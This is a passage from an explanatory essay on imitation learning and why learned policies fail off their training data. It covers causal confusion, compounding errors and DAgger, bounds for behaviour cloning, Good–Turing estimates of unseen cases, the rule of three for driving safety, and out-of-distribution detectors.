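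Networks first trained on a much larger collection of images performed better throughout but had the same weakness. Ten networks for detecting eye disease also had it, as their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

Two models trained on the same driver's log could therefore score equally well on held-out days but drive quite differently on ice, only because their random seeds differed. Training several models and comparing them can reveal some of these cases. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of networks disagreed on 51% of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with about 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Agreement is less informative, since a hundred flat-line models would all predict 80 km/h.

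### Two rules for sharing money

The same ambiguity arises when the imitator is a language model steered with written instructions. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, give an invented example based on the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another. Eight people with $20 each offer 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 dollars. A model told to choose random numbers between 6 and 9 could match these offers, and so could a model told that it is "self-interested but fair".

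Holding back half of the offers as a test doesn't distinguish the two instructions, because both predict that half equally well. Their predictions differ only when the stake changes. With $5 to share, people in the example offer $1 or $2, while the first instruction gives offers larger than the whole stake. Manning and Horton describe this random-number instruction as overfitted to the "whole data-generating process", meaning the particular game and players that produced the offers.

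They recommend starting with instructions that express a theory of why people behave as they do, then checking them against data from a different but related game. They later tested this approach in experiments. Testing each new stake eliminates some bad rules but can't eliminate them all, because "be fair up to $100 and keep everything above that" fits any set of games with stakes up to $100. One needs some reason to think that fairness motivates people and that the same motive will operate in the next game.

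### Learning to brake from the brake light

Rules that fit the same log can also differ in what they treat as the cause of the person's actions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One model is given a view of the road and the dashboard, while another is given only the road. Both fit the log well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly.

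Suppose a log covers 1,000 moments of driving and includes ten stops, each with ten consecutive moments of braking. The light at any moment shows whether the driver was braking the moment before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong at the first moment of each stop, when the light is still off, and at the first moment after it, when the light is still on. With 20 errors in total, the rule agrees with the driver 98% of the time. But if the rule controls the car and the light starts off, the car never brakes, because only braking can turn the light on.

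Held-out moments from the same log would give the rule the same high score. In the log, a pedestrian in the road and an unlit dashboard occur together only for an instant, before the driver reacts. Once the model is driving, that combination persists, and the log has nothing to say about it. Causal theory expresses the difference with two probabilities:

$$p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) \quad \text{and} \quad p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$$

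In this log, the driver brakes 90% of the time when the light happens to be on. If somebody switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake 10% of the time, which is the ordinary rate of braking, because the driver ignores the light.

The car is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to what the model could see. In Pong, they displayed it as a number in the corner of the screen. Models with this extra information needed far more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In Pong, these models predicted held-out actions better than the other models but scored worse when they played. The demonstrations were synthetic, so the experiments show that the method can fail in this way but don't measure how often it does when copying people. De Haan and colleagues also cite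 a simulated driving test in which a model with access to the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better but had about twice as many collisions.

One remedy is to train a single network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, so that each subset gives a candidate rule, and then find out which rule works. The designer can ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the rules disagree, or let each rule act and see which earns the highest score. Both methods need information that isn't in the log. The second picks the rule that performs best, whether or not the demonstrator uses it.

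*GABRIL* (2025) proposes using another source of information, human gaze, to reduce causal confusion. This is plausible for the braking example, because a driver about to stop is more likely to be watching the pedestrian than the dashboard.

### What the demonstrator knew

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both treat the brake light as a case of a hidden common cause. The hazard on the road makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the light. If the camera recorded the hazard, a better method could still find the right rule. The problem is harder if the driver reacted to something missing from the log.

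If the log omits the real cause of a behaviour, the model will attribute the effect to a recorded column, as with the unrecorded traffic on cool days. If the driver slows down when the radio warns of police speed checks, and most checks are on Fridays, the model will learn that this driver is slow on Fridays. The pattern will also hold in held-out weeks, and no amount of extra data of the same kind will reveal the real reason.

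D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have been based on information missing from the photograph. The network would not have these marks for a patient whom no doctor had examined yet.

### When people respond to a new policy

If the police move their checks to Tuesdays, the model will go on predicting slow Fridays. Economists call a more general version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. He argued that governments could not use models estimated from past data to predict the effects of a new policy, because households and firms had adapted their behaviour to the old policy and would adapt again. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. But if a government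 raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the old relationship would no longer hold.

A driver might brake before each speed camera and accelerate after it. A model fitted to a log of these drives might predict every slowdown correctly. The authorities then switch the cameras to measuring average speed between them. The road and the cameras look the same, so the model predicts the same braking and accelerating, but the driver now holds a steady speed. The driver still wants to arrive quickly without a fine, but the best way to do that has changed. This is a particular problem for anyone who fits a model to choose a policy, because adopting the policy can make the model wrong.

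Manning and Horton suggest that language models are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique, "if at all", because they can read a description of a new policy and reason about its consequences. This is an advantage over the camera model, which had no input that could represent the change. But the language model's reasoning may not match what people do, and Manning and Horton say that only a fully specified causal model could guarantee accurate predictions in a new setting.

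One response to the critique is to model what people want instead of the rules they follow, in the hope that their aims will stay the same when the policy changes. But a designer has to infer those aims from behaviour too. Authorities often put cameras at dangerous spots, so a driver who slows down near them might be afraid of fines or of accidents. Both explanations fit the log equally well but predict different behaviour once the cameras are removed.

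## How do an imitator's own errors carry it outside the observed cases?

In most of the examples so far, the imitator failed because something outside it changed, such as the weather, the timing of police checks or the way cameras measured speed. An imitator can also move outside the observed cases when the road and weather stay the same, because its own actions help determine which situation comes next.

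Suppose the dry-road log also records steering, and the driver always stayed within 20 cm of the middle of the lane. The imitator steers slightly too far to the left and drifts to 30 cm. The log has no records from that position, so we can no longer use the good fit to predict what the imitator will do, and another error is more likely. That error might take it to 50 cm, where it is even less reliable. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) describes this loop as a general problem for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. A skilled demonstrator can make it worse, because a driver who never drifts doesn't show how to steer back.

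Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a program that learned to steer in a racing game from screenshots paired with a person's steering. Its errors on held-out data were close to its errors on the training data, but it soon drove off the road, and more data of the same kind didn't help. Bagnell traces the failure to ordinary supervised learning's assumption that predictions have no effect on the world. Held-out data can't reveal the problem because they contain only situations that the demonstrator got into.

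### How fast errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the harm these errors can do. Suppose a task takes *H* successive steps (*H* is called the horizon) and each wrong step loses at most one point. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate per step in the situations the demonstrator meets, which a held-out test measures.

Until its first error, the imitator has done everything the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in situations the demonstrator could have reached. The chance that its first error comes at step *t* is therefore at most ε<sub>t</sub>, the measured error rate for that step. After the first error, assume the worst, which is that the imitator gets every remaining step wrong. An error at step *t* then costs *H* − *t* + 1 points, and never more than *H*. Adding up the steps gives

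$$\text{expected extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t \;=\; H^2\varepsilon$$

If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected number of errors would be *Hε*, which doubles when the length of the task doubles, whereas the bound quadruples.

With an error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, an imitator that recovers at once spends 0.1 steps in error on average. One that never recovers spends about 4.9, which is within the bound of 10. The table also covers an imitator with a 10% chance of recovering at each step, and a longer task.

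| Average steps in error | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers at once | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10% chance of recovering at each step | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| Never recovers | 4.9 | 368 |

All of these imitators would get the same score on held-out data.

Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time from its own previous output. One mistake makes all later predictions wrong until a second mistake cancels it. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, his formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

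In most tasks, mistakes do less damage. Bagnell suggests treating the horizon as the time over which one mistake can keep having effects, rather than as the total number of decisions. A three-hour drive involves thousands of small steering movements, but a slight drift matters for only a few seconds if the driver corrects it. The same is true for an imitator only if it has learned to make that correction.

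### Asking about the imitator's own situations

One of Ross and Bagnell's early remedies was to train a separate model for each step. The first model learns the demonstrator's first action. It then acts, the demonstrator takes over, and a second model learns what the demonstrator does next. Each model learns from the situations the earlier ones produce, including those caused by their mistakes, but a long drive would need thousands of models.

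Ross and colleagues replaced this with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which needs only one model at a time. The designer trains a first model on an ordinary log. That model then drives while the demonstrator gives the steering angle they would have chosen in each situation. The computer records these answers but doesn't act on them. The designer adds them to the log, trains a new model on everything collected so far, and lets it drive. After several rounds, the designer keeps the model that does best in a validation test. The demonstrator can also take the controls for part of the early rounds, since an early model's mistakes lead to many situations that a better model would never reach.

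This restores linear growth because the error rate is now measured in the situations the imitator itself reaches. If the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator in a share ε of those, it makes *Hε* errors over the task, and this count requires no worst-case assumption about what follows the first error.

For other kinds of cost, such as damage to the car, the bound is *uHε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. To see why, suppose the imitator drives the first part of a run and the demonstrator drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the total cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then adds at most *u*. Moving it from the start of the run to the end takes *H* of these one-step moves. For a slight drift *u* is small, but if a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, *u* may be as large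 as *H* and the bound is quadratic again.

The ε in these formulas can also be higher than in ordinary cloning, because the same model has to handle both normal driving and recovery. According to Bagnell, either the prediction problem becomes too hard for the available models, or one of the models produced during training imitates well.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A linear formula turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering command five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 records. With ordinary cloning, extra laps brought no improvement, because they were much alike and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. Bagnell puts its failures at three or four per lap. After five rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did.

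In Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the log contained no examples of getting past one from right beside it. The player trained with DAgger also got stuck, but it learned from the planner's corrections how to get free.

DAgger helped much less in a handwriting test, where a program read words letter by letter and used each guess to help with the next. The program got 83.6% of letters right with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changes only one of the clues to the next letter, since the image of that letter stays the same.

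DAgger needs a demonstrator who can answer questions throughout training, and a setting where the learner can drive badly without doing harm. Its guarantees also require a number of rounds that grows at least roughly in proportion to the horizon, although the kart needed far fewer rounds than there were steps in a lap. The demonstrator's answers may be less reliable than the original log, because they record what the demonstrator thinks they would do in positions they would normally have avoided. This matters more when the aim is to copy the demonstrator faithfully than when it is just to stay on the track.

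Some methods need access to the environment but no further help from the demonstrator. The imitator practises, often in a simulator, and training makes its runs resemble the recorded ones. Cohen (2021) instead studies an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when it is unsure, in an environment that never resets after a mistake.

### When copying alone is enough

For years the quadratic bound was a standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning can often do better than the bound suggests.

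The bound starts from the error rate per step, which doesn't show how errors are distributed among runs. With runs of 100 steps, a rate of 0.001 could mean that about one run in ten contains an error, or that one run in a thousand is wrong from start to finish and the rest are perfect. If the imitator never recovers from an error, the first pattern produces an average of about 4.9 wrong steps per run and the second only 0.1.

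It is therefore more useful to know *p*, the share of runs in which the imitator departs from the demonstrator at all. If the total score for a run can vary by at most *R*, the expected loss is at most *Rp*.

A simple case shows why longer runs need not make *p* larger. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the designer has a million candidate rules, one of which is the demonstrator's. The designer discards every rule that disagrees with the log anywhere. A rule that departs from the demonstrator in a share *p* of runs survives *n* recorded runs with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, which is at most *e*<sup>−pn</sup>. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving rule has

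$$p \le \frac{\ln(1{,}000{,}000/\delta)}{n}$$

For 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.0017, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000. A longer run gives the designer more chances to catch a bad rule, which offsets the rule's extra chances to go wrong.

Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, up to a constant factor, for behaviour cloning with the log loss. This loss is suitable because its total over a run measures how improbable the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions is under the model. If a run earns one point for finishing a lap, *R* is 1 and the bound doesn't depend on the horizon. If every step earns a point, *R* equals *H* and the bound grows linearly, as DAgger's does when mistakes are easy to correct. Foster and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, asking the demonstrator more questions can't improve the bound in general.

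The result depends on several conditions, above all that the candidates include the demonstrator's own rule. If they don't, the designer in the simple case might discard every candidate. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes that there may then be no available rule that leads to the same situations as the demonstrator's. Bagnell had earlier called the assumption that the candidates include the demonstrator's rule "generally far too strict".

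Large networks can represent very complicated rules, but they can't make up for a missing input. Bagnell describes a drone that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees. It sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. A rule that uses only the current image can't copy a pilot's ability to remember the first tree.

The demonstrator must also follow much the same rule throughout the run. If each step needs a separate rule, the number of candidates multiplies with every step, its logarithm grows in proportion to *H*, and quadratic growth can return. The guarantee is weaker for people who vary their behaviour, like the driver who brakes late three times out of ten. Cutting the error to a tenth may then take a hundred times as many runs instead of ten times as many.

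Finally, the bound applies only to new runs in the same environment, with the same range of starting conditions. For example, it no longer applies to laps of a track after somebody has moved the barriers.

The kart's failures are compatible with all this, because a linear formula applied to a small image almost certainly can't reproduce a person's steering exactly, as the main condition requires. DAgger still kept the kart on the track with the same kind of formula, because staying on the track doesn't require steering exactly like the person.

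### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The elimination argument relies on exact matches. An imitator can match a word or a chess move exactly, but if a driver turns the wheel by 3 degrees, a good imitator might turn it by 3.01. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a gradually changing rule very accurately and still have no chance of matching it exactly at a new point. If only exact matches count, every run departs from the demonstrator at the first step, so *p* is 1 and the bound is useless.

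One might expect tiny errors to be harmless if the machine is steady. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore assumed a machine in which the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both when nobody touches the controls and when the demonstrator is in charge. The demonstrator also acts smoothly and without randomness. They proved that, even so, some tasks defeat every smooth imitator that learns only from demonstrations. If ε is the error it is possible to achieve in the demonstrator's situations, the error in use is at least

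$$C \cdot \min\left(1.05^{H}\varepsilon,\; c\right)$$

where *C* is a constant and *c* is a cap that depends on how sharply the imitator's actions may change with the situation. Over 100 steps the factor 1.05<sup>H</sup> is about 130, and over 200 it is about 17,000. The figure of 1.05 comes from tasks that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed for the proof, so it isn't an estimate for real robots.

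The proof uses two machines that the learner can't distinguish using the log. A simplified version uses two carts. On both, any drift from the centre line halves at each step if nobody steers. Turning the wheel to the right moves the first cart right and the second cart left, because the second is wired backwards. Each demonstrator knows their own cart and makes a correction 0.9 times the size of the drift, which leaves the cart 0.4 times as far off on the other side. On the wrong cart, the same steering rule multiplies the drift by 1.4 at each step, so 1 cm becomes 29 cm after ten steps. If neither demonstrator drifted during recording, the learner can't tell which cart the log came from.

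In this version, the learner could stay safe by not steering at all. Simchowitz and colleagues designed their two machines so that not steering copies the recorded behaviour poorly, while any smooth rule that copies it well makes one of the machines unstable. A learner that knew how its machine worked could avoid the problem by using only rules that keep the machine steady.

The theorem covers imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the current situation, plus at most random noise with the same distribution in every situation. Two popular robotics techniques fall outside it. One is action chunking, in which the robot commits to several actions before it looks at the situation again. During a chunk it can't react badly to its own errors, and if the machine is stable, those errors shrink in the meantime.

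The other is the diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages. The range of actions it might choose can vary with the situation, so it doesn't have to settle on a single compromise. With the two carts, an imitator that picked one of the two corrections at random each time would multiply the drift by 0.4 about as often as by 1.4, so the drift would tend to shrink. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that smooth random policies still incur some penalty, although it may be much smaller.

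In a simulation of one of the hard tasks, ordinary cloning went badly off course. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it produced actions in chunks of four or eight. Random controls, or none at all, led to larger errors at first, but those errors didn't build up and ended smaller than those of every learned policy. Doing nothing works well in few practical tasks, which is another reason not to read the theorem as a forecast for robots in general.

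More varied demonstrations also help. If the recorded runs are spread out enough and the demonstrator keeps the machine steady, plain behaviour cloning works, and its errors compound only to a limited extent. The log then includes drifts and the corrections that followed, from which the imitator could learn how the cart's wheel is wired. Designers can produce such data by disturbing the machine while the demonstrator is using it. Without this variety, any method that learns only from demonstrations can fail on a machine that is unstable when left alone, like a pole balanced on a fingertip.

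### Keeping the log at hand

Ordinary cloning uses the log only for training. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) proposes DARP, a method that keeps using the log while the robot acts. In a new situation, DARP finds the most similar recorded situations. For each one, a network proposes an action based on the recorded situation, the demonstrator's action in it, and the difference between that situation and the new one. DARP then combines the proposals, for instance by averaging them.

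If the car is 25 cm to the left of the middle, the nearest records might be from 18 and 20 cm, each with a slight turn to the right. The network can learn from the rest of the log how steering changes with position and propose a slightly sharper turn than those records show. The averaging also keeps the imitator's actions from changing abruptly between nearby situations, as an ordinary network's may where it has little data.

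DARP outperformed standard behaviour cloning by 15 to 46% on a range of simulated control and manipulation tasks, some of which used camera images. It takes less work than DAgger because it needed no further demonstrations, questions to the demonstrator or practice. The gains were in performance, which doesn't show how closely the robots copied a particular person's manner. The method also depends on how it measures similarity, and averaging two different but equally good actions can produce a bad one. Smoothness can't fully solve the problem, since the imitators in the theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues are smooth and still go wrong.

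### Failures in an unchanged world

The kart fell and Mario struggled with obstacles in the same games that supplied the demonstrations. The track and rules were unchanged, and the demonstrator could have carried on without difficulty. These failures come from the feedback loop, in which the imitator's actions affect what it sees next, and so would the gradual drift out of the lane. The car that learned to brake when its brake light was on also fails in an unchanged world, but its failure starts with a mistaken rule.

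Ice, a speeding fine or average-speed cameras can cause an error in the imitator's first prediction under the new conditions, even if it has matched the driver perfectly until then. Running DAgger on dry roads would collect plenty of corrections for a car that drifts, but none for a car on ice. The bound for log-loss cloning doesn't apply on ice either.

To separate failures caused by new conditions from failures caused by the model's own earlier errors, a tester can let the demonstrator drive in the new conditions and check the model's prediction at each step. The model's errors can't affect later situations in this test, because the demonstrator's actions determine them. If the model predicts well here but fails when it drives, its own actions are leading it into situations it handles badly. Similarly, a model of an experimental subject may predict each choice well from the subject's real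 earlier choices but do badly when it has to generate the whole series itself.

Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, point out that common benchmarks, including Atari games and simulated walking robots, test an imitator under the conditions in which it was trained. A good score on these benchmarks is evidence that the imitator copes with its own errors, but not that it can cope with a changed world. Gavenski and Rodrigues instead propose a set of mazes where researchers can change the walls, the start or the goal between training and testing, and where the right moves are always known.

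Outside such tests, the two problems often occur together. On a patch of ice, the dry-road model first errs by driving too fast for the changed weather. If the car then skids, it reaches a position that neither the driver nor the model ever reached on a dry road, and the model has to steer out of it.

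## How often will a system meet a case nobody recorded?

Ice is one case missing from the log in the dry-road example, and a designer would like to know how often the car will meet others. In the 1940s, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate this using only the cases that were recorded. They were working at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) places the origin of the problem.

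### Counting the kinds that appear once

Suppose the designer sorts a million recorded driving scenes into kinds, such as "cyclist passing a parked van" or "loose horse", and 2,000 of these kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next scene is of a kind missing from the log is

$$\frac{\Phi_1}{n} = \frac{2{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.002$$

where Φ<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that appear exactly once and *n* is the number of records. About one scene in 500 will be of a new kind.

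To see why this works, we can shuffle the log and pretend that the last record hasn't happened yet. It will be a surprise if it is the only record of its kind, as 2,000 of the million records are. Every record is equally likely to come last, so the chance of a surprise is 0.002. Strictly, this is the estimate for a log with one record fewer, but one record in a million makes almost no difference. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out that the more obvious method, giving each kind its share of the log, leaves no probability for anything new, because the shares already add up to 1.

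*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case expected squared error of the Good–Turing estimate between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n* for *n* records. With a million records, that is a typical error of about 0.0008, which is small in absolute terms but can be large compared with the probability being estimated. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can guarantee a small relative error without some assumption about how common the kinds are. If no kind appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, even though a deadly event that happens once in ten million scenes could easily be absent from the log.

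The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. It is 1 if any difference between scenes makes them different kinds, and 0 if every scene is simply "car on a road". To fit the working definition of interpolation, two scenes should count as the same kind only if they are alike in everything that affects what the driver does. The designer should also count encounters instead of video frames. If a camera stored 100 frames of one fallen tree, counting frames would treat the tree as something seen many times, and the estimate would be too low.

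### Why more data helps slowly

More data helps quickly if there are few kinds of scene to find. For example, if there were 5,000 equally common kinds, a log of 100,000 scenes would almost certainly contain them all.

Roads probably have a great many rare kinds instead. Suppose the number of kinds in a log of *n* scenes is 4√*n*, so that a million scenes contain 4,000 kinds. New kinds then turn up at a rate equal to the slope of this curve:

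$$\frac{d}{dn}\,4\sqrt{n} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

At a million scenes the rate is 0.002, or one in 500, as before. With ten times as much data, the rate falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

| Scenes in the log | Kinds in the log | Scenes per new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4,000 | 500 |
| 10 million | 12,600 | 1,600 |
| 100 million | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 billion | 126,000 | 16,000 |

Even with 100 million scenes in the log, a fleet that meets 100,000 scenes a day would come across something new about 20 times a day. Reducing the share of new scenes to one in a million would take four trillion logged scenes.

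The square root is an assumption, and the real curve could be steeper. If the number of kinds grew as *n*<sup>0.8</sup>, ten times the data would divide the rate by only 1.6. A designer can plot the number of kinds against the size of the log to see which curve fits, or use the Good–Toulmin estimate. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes this estimate as a way to predict how many new kinds further data will add. For a second batch as large as the first, the designer takes the number of kinds that appeared once, subtracts the number that appeared twice, adds the number that appeared three times, and so on. Under the square-root assumption, this gives 2,000 − 500 + 250 − 156 and so on, or about 1,657. This matches the curve, on which 4√*n* rises from 4,000 to 5,657 when the log doubles.

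### What a clean record proves

An imitator may cope with a new kind of scene, and it may fail in a familiar one, so the rate of new kinds isn't a failure rate. To put a limit on failures, testers have to count them. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

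because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, since a higher rate would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

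It takes far more driving to show that the cars are better than people. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Less serious failures take much less driving to test for because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match people, and the fleet could drive those in two months.

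These figures concern competence, so they would be the same for a car that drove unlike any human. To test fidelity, one could use the same formula but count each clear departure from what the demonstrator would have done as a failure.

### When tomorrow's cases come from somewhere else

The Good–Turing estimate and the rule of three both treat the records as random draws from one source and assume that the next case will come from it too. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) pointed out that the RAND figures likewise hold only if the test cars meet the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

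From a million dry-road scenes, a designer may estimate that one scene in 500 will be new, but that estimate does not apply to icy scenes, because the designer never recorded in winter. Millions of safe miles in a dry climate would not show how the system drives on ice either. The human benchmark also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

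The imitator can also change which situations arise, by drifting into ones that the demonstrator never met. The Good–Turing estimate may then be too low, unless the records include the imitator's own driving, as they do with DAgger.

A designer can check whether the source was stable in the past by estimating the rate of new kinds of case from the records up to June, then comparing it with the rate in July. If the estimate was one in 500 and the July rate was one in 100, something changed. A source that passes this test in July may still change in August.

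### Stopping instead of guessing

Counts of past cases can't rule out a change, so designers may want a system that recognises unfamiliar situations as they arise, and then stops or hands control to a person. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proves guarantees for imitators of this kind when the environment's response to actions can change arbitrarily.

The method needs two sets of data. The first is an ordinary log of situations and actions from the old environment. The second records only the situations that the same demonstrator got into in the new environment, without the actions. Dashcam footage is an example of the second, since it shows the road but not the steering angle.

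The designer keeps every candidate rule that agrees with the whole log and picks one to drive the car. A few of the others serve as validators. At each step the computer works out what action each validator would give, and the car stops as soon as one differs from the driving rule's action. On ice, for example, one rule might hold 80 km/h while another slows to 30, because both fit the dry-road log.

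The car goes wrong if the rule in charge differs from the demonstrator's rule before it differs from any validator. If the demonstrator's rule and 19 validators were all drawn at random from the same pool, each would be equally likely to differ first, so the demonstrator's rule would differ before all 19 validators in at most one run in 20. The designer doesn't know which pool to use, but Goel and colleagues use a theorem from game theory to show that some way of choosing validators does equally well on the recorded situations from the new environment, whichever surviving rule is the demonstrator's.

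The resulting guarantee limits how often the car stops in the old environment and how much worse than the demonstrator it performs in the new one before stopping. Neither limit gets worse with longer runs, as long as the candidate rules don't become more complicated and the maximum total penalty stays the same.

These limits can be loose, however. With the million candidate rules from the earlier example, 95% confidence and 10,000 runs from each environment, the car could still stop in up to 18% of runs in the old environment and incur an extra cost of up to about 70% of the maximum in the new one. A million runs from each would reduce these limits to about 1.6% and 7%. When the environment stayed the same, 10,000 runs were enough to limit departures from the demonstrator to 0.17% of runs.

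Goel and colleagues' limit on how often the car may stop in the new environment applies only when the demonstrator's situations in the two environments overlap, and it loosens as the overlap shrinks. With no overlap, a car that pulled over immediately every time would still satisfy the guarantee. This is hard to avoid because even an infinite log isn't enough to determine what to do in situations it doesn't contain.

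The method is also less useful against surprises than "arbitrary" might suggest, because the designer has to know that winter is coming and film the demonstrator driving in it. The basic guarantee assumes that the demonstrator follows the same rule in both environments. After the authorities switch to average-speed cameras, every surviving rule might still brake at each camera. No validator would then differ, and the car would keep braking at each one. Goel and colleagues have a version for demonstrators who behave differently in the two environments, but its guarantee weakens as the difference grows.

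People who vary their behaviour are also harder to copy, because a single disagreement between two rules may mean little. For them, the method adds up small disagreements until they pass a threshold. Under the bound, halving the error takes up to 32 times as many labelled runs, compared with four times for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. Goel and colleagues prove that in some cases every method of this type needs at least about eight times as many.

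The timing of a handover to a person also matters, because a driver who takes over in mid-skid may be unable to save the car. Goel and colleagues therefore also limit the extra penalty over the whole run, including the part after the handover. They tested a simplified version of the method on a spacecraft-landing game, with 30 runs from each environment and a program as the demonstrator. With a suitable threshold, the imitator almost never handed over in still air but often did once the researchers added wind and a harder initial push.

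### How well systems recognise the unfamiliar

Without footage from the new environment, a system has to detect unfamiliar cases from signs such as low confidence or an unusual internal representation. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* reports that models often extrapolate without warning. Most tests of detectors that could give this warning use image classifiers, and they usually report a score called AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

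In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector based on distance in the network's representation scored 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so the network represented them similarly. An imitator that learned to drive on dry roads could miss the shine of ice for the same reason.

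Better detectors can't fully solve this problem if the network's representation lacks the necessary information. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that representation using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage a real detector wouldn't have. The classifier still couldn't separate the two cleanly on difficult collections.

Low confidence can also be a misleading signal. At the junction where the driver brakes late three times out of ten, a good model is uncertain about the action even though the situation is familiar. Li and colleagues conclude that these methods are unsuited to the task in principle, although they grant that some get reasonable results on benchmarks.

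Those results depend on how unfamiliar the images are. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual division into "near" cases, which are new classes similar to those in training, and "far" cases, such as handwritten digits shown to a model trained on photographs of objects. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) found that detection methods improved reliability notably on far cases but only marginally on near ones. Near cases may be more worrying for an imitator, since an icy road looks a lot like a wet one.

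A classifier's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it detects unfamiliar images. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compared training methods on a photograph collection with many deliberately wrong labels. Among methods with similar accuracy, detection scores ranged from 0.478 to 0.774 on near cases and from 0.566 to 0.761 on far ones.

A detector can score badly because the test is faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector for documents that scored 0.326, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class had accidentally been included in the training data, so the detector correctly treated it as familiar. A check of 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets found no sign that the usual way of building such pairs causes this error.

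None of these experiments tested a model that copies a person's actions, so the scores can't be applied directly to driving. But even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms when new scenes are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of new scenes and raises a false alarm in 5% of familiar ones. If one scene in 500 is new, 10,000 scenes include 20 new ones, of which the detector catches 19, along with 499 false alarms. A driver who had to take over at every alarm would do so about 26 times for each new scene.

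## How far has copied driving and manual skill carried over to new places?
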